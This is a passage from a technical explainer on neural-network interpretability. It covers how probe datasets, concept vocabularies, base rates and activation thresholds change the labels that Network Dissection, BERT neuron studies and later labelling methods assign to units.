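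A concept can also miss the cutoff because it is rare in the dataset. The activation mask covers 0.5% of positions, so by the size bound on IoU, a concept that covers less than about one pixel in 5,000 cannot reach 0.04 even if the unit detects it perfectly. A unit might respond strongly to both horses and pool tables and still miss the cutoff for either one in a dataset where that concept is rare enough.

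### Missing names

Network Dissection can only label a unit with a concept annotated in the probe dataset. Bau and colleagues warned when they introduced the method that a unit matching a concept missing from their dataset, Broden, will not score well, even if the concept is clear to people.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labelled the output units of a ResNet18 trained on Places365. Each output unit stands for one class, so its correct label is that class's name. Network Dissection takes its labels from Broden, which contains the names of 267 of the 365 classes, so it could not have named the other 98 units correctly. It got 44% of the 267 right.

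When a dataset has no name for what a hidden unit detects, the gap is harder to notice, because the unit may still get a plausible label. La Rosa and Gilpin found a unit that appeared to respond to shops or shop windows. ADE20k has no label for either, and the unit was labeled "trade name" with an IoU of 0.093, well above the usual cutoff. After they added the missing words and had a segmentation model mark the matching regions, the label included the new words and its score rose. They also probed units with an extended, 847-class version of ADE20k. For the strongest activations, the average IoU with human annotations was 0.098, compared with 0.070 for the ordinary version. This suggests that the ordinary version lacks some specific concepts that units detect, although the 0.098 average comes from a sample of 50 units and the 0.070 average from 512.

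ADE20k and Pascal differ in both their label names and their images, so the experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues can't show how much each contributes. Oikarinen and Weng varied them separately. Their method uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, to measure how well a word fits a picture, so it can combine any images with any list of words. They applied it to the output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and scored how close each label was in meaning to the true class name, with 1 being a perfect match.

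| Probe images | Available names | Average similarity to the true name |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Broden concepts | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | 3,000 words | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | 10,000 words | 0.47 |
| ImageNet | 20,000 common English words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet class names | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 common English words | 0.37 |
| Broden | 20,000 common English words | 0.39 |
| ImageNet and Broden | 20,000 common English words | 0.52 |

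The choice of images and the choice of concept list affect the score by similar amounts. Replacing Broden's concepts with 20,000 words raised the score by 0.11 when the images were fixed, and replacing Broden's images with ImageNet's raised it by 0.13 when the words were fixed. The score of 0.97 is a special case because that concept list consists of the correct answers. Images from ImageNet, which also supplied the network's training images, worked best, and adding Broden's images to them did almost no harm. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to hidden units, which are harder to judge than output units because they may have no single correct label.

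Ramaswamy and colleagues have some evidence that the images matter even when the concept names are the same. They used TCAV, which looks for the direction in a layer's activity that best separates pictures with a concept from pictures without it. For each of 32 concepts that occur in more than 1% of images, they found one direction with ADE20k and another with Pascal, then compared the two. The average cosine similarity was 0.087, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The two directions for "chair" had a similarity of only 0.034, although each separated chair pictures from others well on its own dataset.

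We can't attribute all of the low similarity to the change of dataset. In a space with 512 dimensions, many different directions can separate the same pictures about equally well, so two random samples of ADE20k might also give rather different directions for "chair". Ramaswamy and colleagues did not report that comparison.

Labels can change even when the images and the list of names stay the same, if the pixels are annotated differently. La Rosa and Gilpin used ADE20k images and names to label all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on Places365, once with human annotations and once with masks from a segmentation model. As in La Rosa's earlier work, they labelled five groups of each unit's activations, from weakest to strongest. The two versions shared 91% of their labels in the second-weakest group but only 56% in the strongest.

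Some of these differences are trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what was probably the same object. In other cases the model made mistakes, such as marking upright tanks as arcade machines. Other units seemed to respond to a visual pattern that ADE20k has no name for, and each version used a different substitute label. The weaker groups agree more often partly because they tend to get the same default labels, so their higher agreement is weak evidence that the method is reliable.

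### How common each thing is

IoU depends on how often a concept occurs in the dataset, so a unit's label can change with the concept's frequency even if the unit responds to each image as before. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, while chairs are about equally common in both, at 13.5% and 16.7%. They suspect that such differences in frequency caused the explanations to change.

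Suppose that a unit is active on 30% of pictures with a dog, 12% of pictures with a chair and 1% of all others, and that no picture has both. To keep the arithmetic simple, count whole images instead of pixels, and take 10,000 images from each dataset:

| | Pascal | ADE20k |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a dog | 1,200 | 50 |
| of which active | 360 | 15 |
| Images with a chair | 1,350 | 1,670 |
| of which active | 162 | 200 |
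| Other images | 7,450 | 8,280 |
| of which active | 75 | 83 |
| All active images | 597 | 298 |
| IoU for "dog" | 360 / 1,437 = 0.25 | 15 / 333 = 0.05 |
| IoU for "chair" | 162 / 1,785 = 0.09 | 200 / 1,768 = 0.11 |

The unit is labelled a dog detector on Pascal and a chair detector on ADE20k, but it behaves identically on both, with a dog picture two and a half times as likely to activate it as a chair picture. A person who looked at a random sample of the images that activate it would also change the label, since 60% of them show a dog on Pascal and 67% show a chair on ADE20k.

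A score that is less sensitive to base rates would give the unit the same label on both datasets. Balanced accuracy, for example, averages the share of dog pictures that activate the unit and the share of other pictures that do not. It is 0.64 for "dog" on both datasets, compared with 0.53 for "chair" on Pascal and 0.55 on ADE20k, so the label is "dog" on both.

Differences in base rates alone probably explain few of the 69 real changes. The invented unit's losing label still passes the cutoff on both datasets, which Ramaswamy and colleagues found for only seven of the real units. Unit 185, one of the other 62, went from "chair" on ADE20k to "horse" on Pascal. Its score for "chair" fell from 0.077 to 0.011, although chairs are nearly as common in Pascal, while the invented unit's score for "chair" fell only from 0.11 to 0.09. Either the chairs in Pascal activate the network differently, or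 the unit's activation threshold is higher on Pascal.

Testing the base-rate explanation directly would take little work. One could remove dog pictures from Pascal at random until dogs were as rare as in ADE20k, do the same for other concepts, and count how many of the original labels returned. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not try this.

### What else is in the picture

A concept can be equally common in two datasets but appear in different surroundings. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at random images of several scenes and found that Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Pascal's tree farm images also include people, unlike ADE20k's.

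The choice of image dataset affects labels because the score cannot separate things that always appear together. La Rosa and colleagues give the example of a unit that is active on pictures of planes in the sky. It may detect planes, or only planes against a sky. If every plane in the probe dataset is flying, both descriptions fit equally well. Unit 435 may be a real example. It was labeled "runway" with ADE20k and "airplane" with Pascal, and runways and airplanes often appear in the same photograph.

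The problem is worse when the concept list has no name for what a unit detects, such as bedding. In photographs of whole bedrooms, a bedding unit's mask would fall mainly on beds. In close-ups of sleeping cats, the bedding surrounds the animal, and a coarse activation map could easily extend onto the cat. The label could then be "bed" with one dataset and "cat" with the other. Something similar may have happened to unit 184, whose label changed from "cradle" with ADE20k to "cat" with Pascal, but no one has checked.

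Yan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case where such a confusion would be dangerous. A network that diagnoses pneumonia has a unit labeled "lung opacity", but the unit responds to markings that one hospital puts on its X-rays. If all the X-rays with opacities in the dataset come from that hospital, no choice of score or threshold will reveal the mistake. X-rays with opacities from a hospital that doesn't use such markings would reveal it, because the unit would stay inactive. A label that changes with the dataset can therefore be useful. Someone who knows both labels of unit 435 has a reason to test it on empty runways and on planes in the air, which neither label alone would have suggested.

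### A threshold that moves with the images

Network Dissection always counts the top 0.5% of positions as active, so the activation threshold T depends on the images. When a dataset contains fewer things that strongly activate a unit, T is lower and weaker responses count as active.

Here is a unit whose label changes for this reason. On horses, its activation is always above 5, and at half of all horse positions it is above 8. On chairs, it is spread evenly between 3 and 5. Everywhere else it stays below 3. Dataset A has many horses and dataset B has few:

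| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Positions on horses | 1% | 0.05% |
| Positions on chairs | 2% | 2% |
| T, the value that 0.5% of positions exceed | 8 | 4.55 |
| Share of the mask on horses | 100% | 10% |
| Share of the mask on chairs | 0% | 90% |
| IoU for "horse" | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| IoU for "chair" | 0 | 0.22 |

In dataset A, the strongest horse positions fill the entire half percent. In dataset B, all the horse positions together fill only a tenth of it and the strongest chair positions fill the rest, so the label changes from "horse" to "chair". If T stayed at 8, the unit would score 0.50 for "horse" and 0 for "chair" in both datasets.

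The pattern resembles that of unit 185, whose score for "chair" fell almost to zero on Pascal while its score for "horse" rose from 0.014 to 0.153. If horses, like dogs, are much more common in Pascal, they may have raised T above the unit's response to chairs. This is a guess, because Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report the values of T. With those values, readers could check every unit in the list, because if T is about the same on both datasets, something else must have changed the label.

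A moving threshold also counts half a percent of the positions as active even when no image contains what the unit detects, and some concept will overlap best with those positions. With a fixed T, the mask could be empty, and the unit would then correctly get no label.

La Rosa and Gilpin used ADE20k to label the 2,048 units of a ResNet50 that recognises bird species, a task that has little to do with ADE20k's images. Their procedure groups activations by strength instead of using a fixed quantile, but the groups still depend on the probe images. Among the best-fitting concepts for the strongest activations were "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22, although the network's training images contain neither. "Pool table" was also the least reliable ADE20k label in the experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, so something about ADE20k's pool tables may activate units that have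 nothing to do with them.

The pool-table score is higher than any of the 246 scores that Ramaswamy and colleagues list, so a strict IoU cutoff would not have caught it. People looking at the masks did not catch it either. In a study with 100 participants, La Rosa and Gilpin asked how many of the concepts in a label appeared in the active regions, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The ADE20k labels for the bird network averaged 3.17, and labels that came from bird photographs and a list of bird-related concepts averaged 3.32. But when participants rated how relevant the concepts were to the task, the ADE20k labels averaged 1.51 and the bird labels 4.30. This gap is partly due to the researchers having adapted the second list to birds. Still, the ADE20k labels had little to do with recognising birds, even though they described the unit's behaviour on ADE20k about as well as the bird labels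 described it on birds.

### Choosing images that match the training data

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset whose images resemble those the network learned from. They add that an explanation holds only for images like those in the probe dataset. The results with CLIP-Dissect and the bird network support this view, since labels were more accurate or more relevant when the images matched the training data. The team admits that the advice is hard to follow because few datasets have concept labels.

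Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how well a probe dataset matches the training data by replacing the last layer of the Places365 scene classifier with a new one, which they trained on the probe images to reproduce the network's original predictions. The new layer agreed with the original network on 63.7% of images with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k. A bird classifier reached 89.3% in the same test with images from its own dataset. They conclude that ADE20k is somewhat closer to Places365 than Pascal is, but still far from covering it. They also treat the percentages as a strict upper limit on how much of the network any explanation based on that dataset could capture.

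The limit is not strict, because the original last layer takes the same inputs as the new one and scores 100% by reproducing its own predictions. The new layer fell short because the probe images were inadequate for training it. This may be because they look different from the training images or because there are too few of them to learn 365 classes. ADE20k has almost twice as many images as Pascal, which could account for part of its lead. Training on equally large samples of both would have made the comparison fairer.

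A dataset that matches the training data less closely can give a label that is more informative about what a unit can detect. ADE20k is the better match for this network, but with it unit 257 is labeled "tent" with a score of 0.042, barely above the cutoff. With Pascal, the same unit scores 0.279 for "bus", which means that at least 27.9% of its mask lies on buses. Matching the training data makes sense for explaining how the network handles the kind of picture it learned from. If people will use the network on other pictures, such as family snapshots of dogs, the labels should come from pictures like those.

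## Why did one BERT neuron seem to encode different concepts on different texts?

Neuron 221 of the language model BERT seemed to detect song titles in one collection of texts and dated historical events in another. This happened mainly because each collection occupies its own region of the space in which BERT represents sentences, and the sentences that activate the neuron most are those at the edge of that region. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) reported the case in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They used the term "interpretability illusion" for the effect in which a neuron's activations appear to encode one simple concept but actually encode something far more complex.

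Later papers have used the term "interpretability illusion" for other mistakes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) applies it to experiments that edit a network's activations along one direction, where the edit can change the output even if the network does not normally use that direction. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* applies it to averages that obscure differences between individual cases. In its example, pushing a model's activations along a direction smoothly shifted its average answer about gun rights, but many individual answers moved the opposite way.

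### Four corpora and one neuron

BERT, which Google released in 2018, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), adds a special marker at the front, and passes them all through 12 layers. Each layer turns every token, including the marker, into a list of 768 numbers called an embedding. Because the marker doesn't stand for any word, researchers often treat its last-layer embedding as a summary of the whole sentence, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. They call each of the 768 positions in that embedding a neuron, and a neuron's activation on a sentence is the number at its position.

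They took sentences from four corpora:

- Quora Question Pairs, which contains questions that people asked on the website Quora
- QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia that may answer them
- Wikipedia
- BookCorpus, a collection of novels.

BERT had learned from Wikipedia and the novels, so two of the four match its training data.

For a given neuron and corpus, an annotator read the ten top-activating sentences and judged whether they had a pattern in common.

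For neuron 221, the top Quora questions looked like song titles, the top Wikipedia passages described historical events with dates, and the top sentences from novels had a third pattern. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, calls the three labels "confident but mutually incompatible". A researcher with only one of these corpora would have had no reason to doubt the label.

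To find out how common such patterns are, the team also had annotators read sets of sentences that did not come from neurons:

| How the team chose the sentences | Number of sets | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest on a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest on a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of all 768 numbers, and it produced patterns about as often as a neuron did.

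Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. If 80% of sets have a pattern, a neuron has patterns on about 3.2 of the four corpora on average. The first pattern is new by definition, so 1.5 of the other 2.2 are also new. A pattern found on a further corpus therefore differed from the earlier ones about two times in three.

These figures come from few neurons. The paper gives the first count as 25 neurons, but its counts for the separate corpora add up to 25, so these must be 25 neuron-corpus pairs. If the annotators saw each neuron on all four corpora, that would be about six of the 768 neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the paper reports no confidence intervals. A standard 95% interval runs from 61% to 91% for the neuron sets and from 5% to 31% for the random sentences. The true intervals are probably wider, because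 sets from the same neuron or the same annotator are not independent. The blinding was also only partial, so some annotators' expectations may have influenced their judgements. None of this can explain a gap as large as the one between 80% and 14%, but the average of 2.5 patterns is much less certain.

### Why different sentences come out on top

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that the corpora occupy separate regions of the embedding space, each containing only a narrow range of the sentences that English allows. The evidence is that a linear classifier, which can only draw flat boundaries through the space, can tell from a sentence's embedding which corpus it came from.

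An invented example shows how this leads to different labels. The table gives a neuron's activations on sentences about various themes:

| Corpus | Theme | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Quora | songs | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Quora | cooking | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Quora | software | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Wikipedia | dated battles | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Wikipedia | towns | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Novels | farewells | 0.0 to 0.1 |
| Novels | meals | −0.2 to −0.1 |

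The neuron gets the label "songs" on Quora, "dated battles" on Wikipedia and "farewells" on the novels. Each label correctly describes the texts that activate the neuron most in that corpus. But a Quora question about software activates the neuron more than any text about a battle does, so the Wikipedia label would predict activations on Quora very poorly.

The real neurons show the same kind of gap. When the team compared the activation ranges of the top ten sentences from different corpora, only 38% of the ranges overlapped. In the other cases, all ten sentences from one corpus had higher activations than any of the ten from the other. The activation needed to reach the top ten therefore depends on the corpus, just as the activation needed to reach the top half percent in Network Dissection depends on the images.

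The activation ranges are better evidence than the linear classifier because they describe individual neurons. Quora's corpus consists of questions, and novels are full of dialogue and the past tense. A classifier that uses all 768 numbers can separate the corpora by these differences in style even if their activations for neuron 221 overlap almost completely.

The corpora's separate regions of embedding space explain why the top sentences differ between corpora, but not why those within one corpus share a pattern. Ten sentences with a high number at position 221 could differ in every other respect, since the other 767 numbers can vary. The second proposed cause is that the top ten sentences often have similar embeddings, and sentences with similar embeddings tend to be alike. To test this, the team calculated a locality score, which measures how close a set's sentences are to each other,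 for the sets that annotators had found meaningful and those they had found meaningless. Sets whose sentences were closer together were more likely to look meaningful, which supports the explanation.

Some of this clustering may be specific to these corpora. Quora Question Pairs tests whether a model can recognise duplicate questions, so it contains many near-copies. If one question about a song reaches the top ten, its near-copy probably will too. Removing near-duplicates before ranking the sentences would show how much they contribute to the clustering.

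The third cause is that people see patterns readily. Annotators found a pattern in 14% of the random sets, and individual annotators reported patterns at very different rates. This can account for only a small part of the result. Suppose that annotators notice every real pattern and also report one in 14% of the sets that have none. If x is the share of neuron sets with a real pattern, then

x + 0.14 (1 − x) = 0.80

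which gives an x of about 0.77. On this estimate, most of the patterns that annotators saw were really in the sentences. Their mistake would lie in the next step, from a pattern in ten sentences to a claim about the neuron.

The differences between annotators matter more when comparing neuron sets with sets of random sentences. If a lenient annotator happened to read mostly neuron sets and a strict one read mostly random sentences, the gap between the two kinds of sets would widen. Comparing the two kinds within each annotator's judgements would remove this problem.

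### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues sort concepts by how widely they hold. A direction in the embedding space encodes a global concept if sentences further along it express more of the concept in any text. It encodes a dataset-level concept if this is true within one corpus but not in others. A local concept holds only in a small neighbourhood, such as the sentences furthest along the direction, with no trend across the rest of the corpus.

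P, Q and R are three invented neurons whose ten most activating sentences on Quora are all about music, so a reader of those sentences would label all three "music". The table divides each full corpus into fifths, from the least to the most activating sentences for each neuron, and gives the share of sentences about music in each fifth.

| Fifth | P, Quora | P, Wikipedia | Q, Quora | Q, Wikipedia | R, Quora | R, Wikipedia |
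|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1% | 2% | 1% | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| Second | 2% | 3% | 2% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Third | 3% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 2% | 4% |
| Fourth | 4% | 5% | 4% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Highest | 5% | 6% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 5% |

Music is a global concept for P, as far as two corpora can show. For Q it is a dataset-level concept, because the trend appears only on Quora. For R it is a local concept, because the ten music questions at the top are too few to affect the share of music questions in a fifth of a large corpus.

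The team looked for global concepts in BERT using single tokens, which a computer can count without annotators. For each neuron-token pair, they checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation increased. In a single corpus, about 23% to 30% of pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four corpora.

The chance rate of 1.7% would fit a division into five groups, as in the invented table. Five groups can be ordered in 120 ways. The token's frequency rises from each group to the next in one of those orders and falls in another, so the chance of a steady rise or fall is 2 in 120.

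Most of the trends in a single corpus are therefore not global. Comparing 1.9% with the rates for single corpora suggests that only 6% to 8% of those trends hold everywhere. This estimate agrees with the findings for neuron 221 and, unlike the annotation, doesn't depend on human judgement or on the top ten sentences.

Some neurons do seem to have the same relation to a token in all four corpora, which Bolukbasi and colleagues treat as tentative evidence for global directions. They found that 1.9% of pairs passed in all four. That is close to the chance rate of 1.7%, but the chance rate applies to a single corpus. By chance alone, a pair would pass in all four about once in 13 million times. A fairer comparison uses the pass rates the team observed in each corpus. If passing in one corpus were independent of passing in another, about 0.5% of pairs would pass in all four. The observed rate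 is almost four times as high.

The factor of four is weaker evidence than it seems, because some pairs may be more likely than others to pass in any corpus. Common tokens, for instance, have steadier frequencies than rare ones. Suppose half of all pairs have a 44% chance of passing in each corpus and the other half have a 10% chance, independently each time. On average, 27% of pairs would pass in a single corpus and 1.9% would pass in all four, even though no neuron has a consistent meaning. Requiring the token to move in the same direction in every corpus guards against this, since four unrelated trends agree in direction only one time in eight.

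A steady trend also passes the test however small it is, so a token that rises from 3.0% to 3.1% over the five groups counts the same as one that rises from 1% to 10%. And a token is a poor substitute for a concept. A neuron that follows the question mark in all four corpora has a global direction by this test, but few people would call that an explanation of the neuron. The count shows that consistent directions probably exist, but not that they are useful as labels.

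### What kind of neuron is neuron 221?

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied one model, mostly its last layer, though a brief check of layers 2 and 7 gave similar results. The scope of their finding depends largely on how a neuron is defined.

Tigges and colleagues, whose work on a newer language model supports labelling neurons, use "neuron" differently, to mean a hidden unit in an MLP, the smaller network inside each layer of a language model. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which makes the unit somewhat more likely to learn a separate role. The 768 positions of BERT's embedding don't pass through such a function. This may be why random directions did as well as neurons in BERT, whereas in AlexNet the units matched human concepts far better than random mixtures of them did.

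*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that MLP neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. The BERT experiment did not examine MLP neurons, so it does not contradict this result. Neuron 221 is not evidence that hidden units cannot have stable labels.

Using the marker may have strengthened the illusion. BERT was originally trained to use the marker to predict whether one passage followed another in a document. Topic and style are useful clues for that task, and they also distinguish a Quora question from a line in a novel. The embeddings of individual words might depend less on the corpus, but the experiment did not include them.

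A search for "knowledge neurons" in BERT found neurons associated with particular facts, which at first seems to conflict with the illusion. But the search looked at hidden units, selected them for their effect on a fact, and used short sentences written to express that fact. Any of these differences could explain why the neurons seemed more consistent. Testing the same units on ordinary sentences from several corpora would show whether the search had found global concepts or only concepts that hold for that kind of sentence.

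It is also unclear what "far more complex" thing neuron 221 encodes. The neuron might respond to several unrelated things, or to one hard-to-name thing that song titles and dated events share. Its values might also mean nothing except in combination with those of the other 767 neurons. The annotators' labels are not enough to determine which of these possibilities is true.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, tried to find out without using a corpus what BERT neurons encode. They sampled 924 neurons across all 12 layers and constructed an artificial input for each. They started from a random input one word long and changed it in 5,000 small steps to increase the neuron's activation. The result did not have to correspond to any real word.

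The artificial inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3, or 3% as much, for the word in BERT's vocabulary that activated each neuron most. The artificial inputs were also unlike any word. Their average similarity to the closest word was 0.12, whereas "sofa" and "couch" score 0.67 and "sofa" and "unit" score 0.15. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons do not encode words. To check that their method could recover a word when there was one to find, they optimised inputs for groups of 250 neurons that a particular word activates strongly. The closest word to the result was the right one in 67% of cases.

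These results are evidence against naming a BERT neuron after a single word, but they are weaker evidence about labels derived from sentences. The experiment used one-word inputs, and a full sentence might activate a neuron much more than an isolated word can. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial inputs may be adversarial, meaning that they lie in parts of the input space that no text reaches. A label does not have to explain an activation of 42.5 if no sentence can produce it. The method does not depend on a corpus, but it may describe how the neuron behaves on inputs it will never receive.

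### Does mixing the corpora help?

If the trouble comes from narrow corpora, a broad one might avoid it. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, make this argument for what they call next-token neurons. These are MLP neurons in the last layers of a model that help it produce one particular word. To find them, the team compared each neuron's output weights with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary:

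s = max over t of ⟨w, e(t)⟩

w is the vector of the neuron's output weights, e(t) is the embedding of token t, and the angle brackets are the dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. A neuron whose weights match the embedding of "go" makes the model more likely to write "go" next. In GPT-2 Large, they took the 40 neurons with the highest scores in each of the last five layers.

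Neo and colleagues ran 10,000 passages from the Pile, a corpus that combines code, books, academic writing and other sources, and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. They give two reasons why the illusion may not affect their neurons: a next-token neuron should predict its token in any context, and the top passages came from several parts of the Pile. In the 50 cases they counted, the passages came from 4.3 parts on average and never from only one.

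The first reason is the stronger one. The label "go" comes from the weights, so no choice of probe dataset can change it. But it describes only what the neuron does to the output, not which texts activate it. In one of the team's examples, the "number" neuron received input from one part of the network in phrases such as "peaked at number one" and from another part in phrases such as "passport number". On a corpus of music charts, its top examples would suggest rankings, and on a corpus of official forms they would suggest identification. The input label would therefore depend on the corpus, although both labels are compatible with the output label "predicts the word 'number'".

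The variety of the top passages is weaker evidence, because Neo and colleagues did not label the neurons separately on each part of the Pile and so could not check whether the labels would have agreed. They also note that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its highest activations only in one kind of text, such as ordinary prose.

If the corpora were pooled, a single corpus would often supply all of a BERT neuron's top activations, judging by how rarely the neurons' activation ranges overlap between corpora. In the invented example, Quora's song questions would take all of the top places. The annotator would see one clear pattern and label the neuron "songs", with no sign that anything was wrong. Adding a corpus of recipes with activations above 0.9 would change the label. Mixing corpora prevents contradictory labels, but the label may still reflect whichever corpus reaches the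 highest values.

*NeuronScope* (2026) pools strongly activating passages from web text and a large set of chatbot conversations, then uses them to explain neurons in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. It allows each neuron several distinct concepts and counts them, which suits a neuron like 221 better than choosing one concept. The count still depends on the two sources, though, so it could be too low for a neuron that also responds to something found mainly in novels.

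Keeping the corpora separate is more informative than pooling them, because a researcher can write a description from one corpus and check whether it predicts activations on the others. For the invented neuron, the description "songs" would fail this test on Wikipedia, where activations are higher for text about battles.

### Newer language models

Bolukbasi and colleagues called for others to replicate their work. The closest studies of newer models test whether a neuron keeps the same role on different texts, but they do not have people label the sentences that most activate the same neuron in each of several corpora.

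"Hallucination neurons" are neurons whose activity is supposed to indicate that a model is giving a false answer. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested classifiers based on such neurons in five models. Each classifier's score was the probability that it ranked a random false answer above a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. The classifiers scored 0.783 in the subject area they were trained on and 0.563 in other areas. The drop was at least 0.16 in every model. For some pairs of subject areas, the score fell below 0.5, so neurons associated with false answers in one area were associated with correct answers in the other.

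*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found more consistency across datasets. The study tested two small Gemma models on three sets of questions, including a medical one. No single neuron was predictive on all three sets, but the classifiers still transferred, and one neuron in layer 16 kept its role when both the dataset and the model changed.

In the BERT paper's terms, "hallucination" looks mostly like a dataset-level concept for these neurons. These studies are more worrying than the BERT experiment for anyone who wants to use the labels. The BERT annotators worked only from top examples, but these classifiers learned from both false and correct answers, and the neurons' relation to hallucination still often failed to hold on new subjects.

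Neurons that respond to several unrelated kinds of text are likely to produce the original illusion, and *DUNE* (2026) describes three of them in a small Gemma 3 model. One responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to chemical, biological and software-related passages, and the last to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The last neuron could easily get the label "mathematical notation" on a corpus of mathematics papers, but not on novels. Its automated description still scored 0.93, the highest of the three, so a good score on one mixture of texts doesn't guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning.

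Tigges and colleagues found that such mixtures were less of a problem in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They grouped each neuron's activations by the function they served in the model. Most neurons had only one function, or one that mattered far more than the rest. But this result also depends on the texts. One of their neurons responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. How often it responds to tornadoes depends on how often the texts mention them, and in a corpus of weather reports, a reader might notice that response first.

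In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents the results came from. The post argues that interpretability is most needed for unexpected behaviour, so labels should also hold on unusual texts. It suggests testing them on gibberish, tokens known to make models behave strangely, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. These tests are harder than moving from Quora to Wikipedia, and a label could fail them even if it is stable on ordinary text.

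Shone and Dunlap define a neuron by what it adds to the model's output instead of by the texts that activate it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both on a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel (John the Evangelist). Someone labeling this neuron from its top examples might choose "password cracking" if the texts were about computer security and "the Gospels" if they were religious. Its existing automated description, which is based on when the neuron is active, does not mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

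So some labels that contradict each other across corpora may each describe part of one consistent role. This is hard to check for neuron 221 because BERT originally used the marker's last-layer embedding only to judge whether two passages belonged together. The embedding therefore doesn't produce output words that could suggest a better label.

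## Do newer labelling methods avoid these choices?

Newer labelling methods avoid some of these choices, but most add a setting of their own. Several have no activation threshold or no fixed concept vocabulary. All of them still run the network on a set of inputs, and the labels depend on that set.

Oikarinen and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and found that nearly all ways of scoring a label share a common form. These methods represent the unit as a list of activations, one per probe input, and the concept as a second list of how strongly it is present in each input. The score is a function of the two lists. Methods differ in the function, the probe dataset, who or what fills in the second list, and whether an entry stands for a whole input or a single pixel or word. A new method usually changes only one or two of these.

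### Letting a rule set the threshold

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, labelled units in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce pictures instead of classifying them. They gave each pair of a unit and a concept its own activation threshold, the value that maximises

I(mask, concept) / H(mask, concept)

I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a pixel lies in the activation mask helps in guessing whether it shows the concept. H is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about both. The ratio, called the information quality ratio, is 0 if mask and concept are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Bau and colleagues found the threshold on a separate set of images, computed the IoU at that threshold, and gave the unit the concept with the highest IoU.

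Here is the rule applied to the invented unit whose label flipped from "horse" to "brown" when tau rose from 0.005 to 0.04:

| | tau = 0.005 | tau = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Information quality ratio, "horse" | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| IoU, "horse" | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Information quality ratio, "brown" | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| IoU, "brown" | 0.05 | 0.25 |

If these are the only two settings available, the rule picks the strict one for "horse" and the loose one for "brown". The label is then "brown", which scores 0.25 against 0.22 for "horse". Ranking the concepts by the information quality ratio would give "horse", at 0.12 against 0.09. So the researcher no longer chooses tau, but the choice of ranking score can still decide the label. The two concepts are also no longer scored on the same activations, so a reader needs to know which threshold was used for the chosen label.

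The rule removes the size limit on IoU for large concepts. One unit in a generator of dining rooms matched "table" with an IoU of 0.34. With the usual top 0.5% of positions active, that score would be possible only if tables covered less than 1.5% of all pixels, which is implausible for dining rooms. However, the group used a fixed share again, the top 1%, for its scene classifier in 2020.

A generator makes its own probe images, so nobody has to choose an outside dataset. The vocabulary is still fixed, because the concepts were marked by a segmentation model trained on ADE20k, which could mark only 336 kinds of object, 29 parts and 25 materials. The model also made mistakes on unrealistic pictures, and some units in an older bedroom generator got labels such as "sky" and "building". Bau and colleagues removed these by ignoring units whose pictures looked too unrealistic on a standard measure.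 This required another cutoff, and they write that the right value depends on the kind of image. They also kept an IoU cutoff, now 0.05.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues asked people to describe the top-activating images of 512 units in a living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method gave 154 of these units a label above the cutoff, and raters accepted 149 of those labels. For one of the five rejected labels, people saw 20 images and wrote "sofa", while the method used 1,000 images and chose "ceiling". Bau and colleagues count this as an error of the method, but "ceiling" may better describe what the unit does most of the time. Another unit responded to white bars at the top and bottom of the picture. People noticed the bars at once, but the segmentation model had no category for them, so the method gave the unit no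 confident label.

### Scores without a threshold

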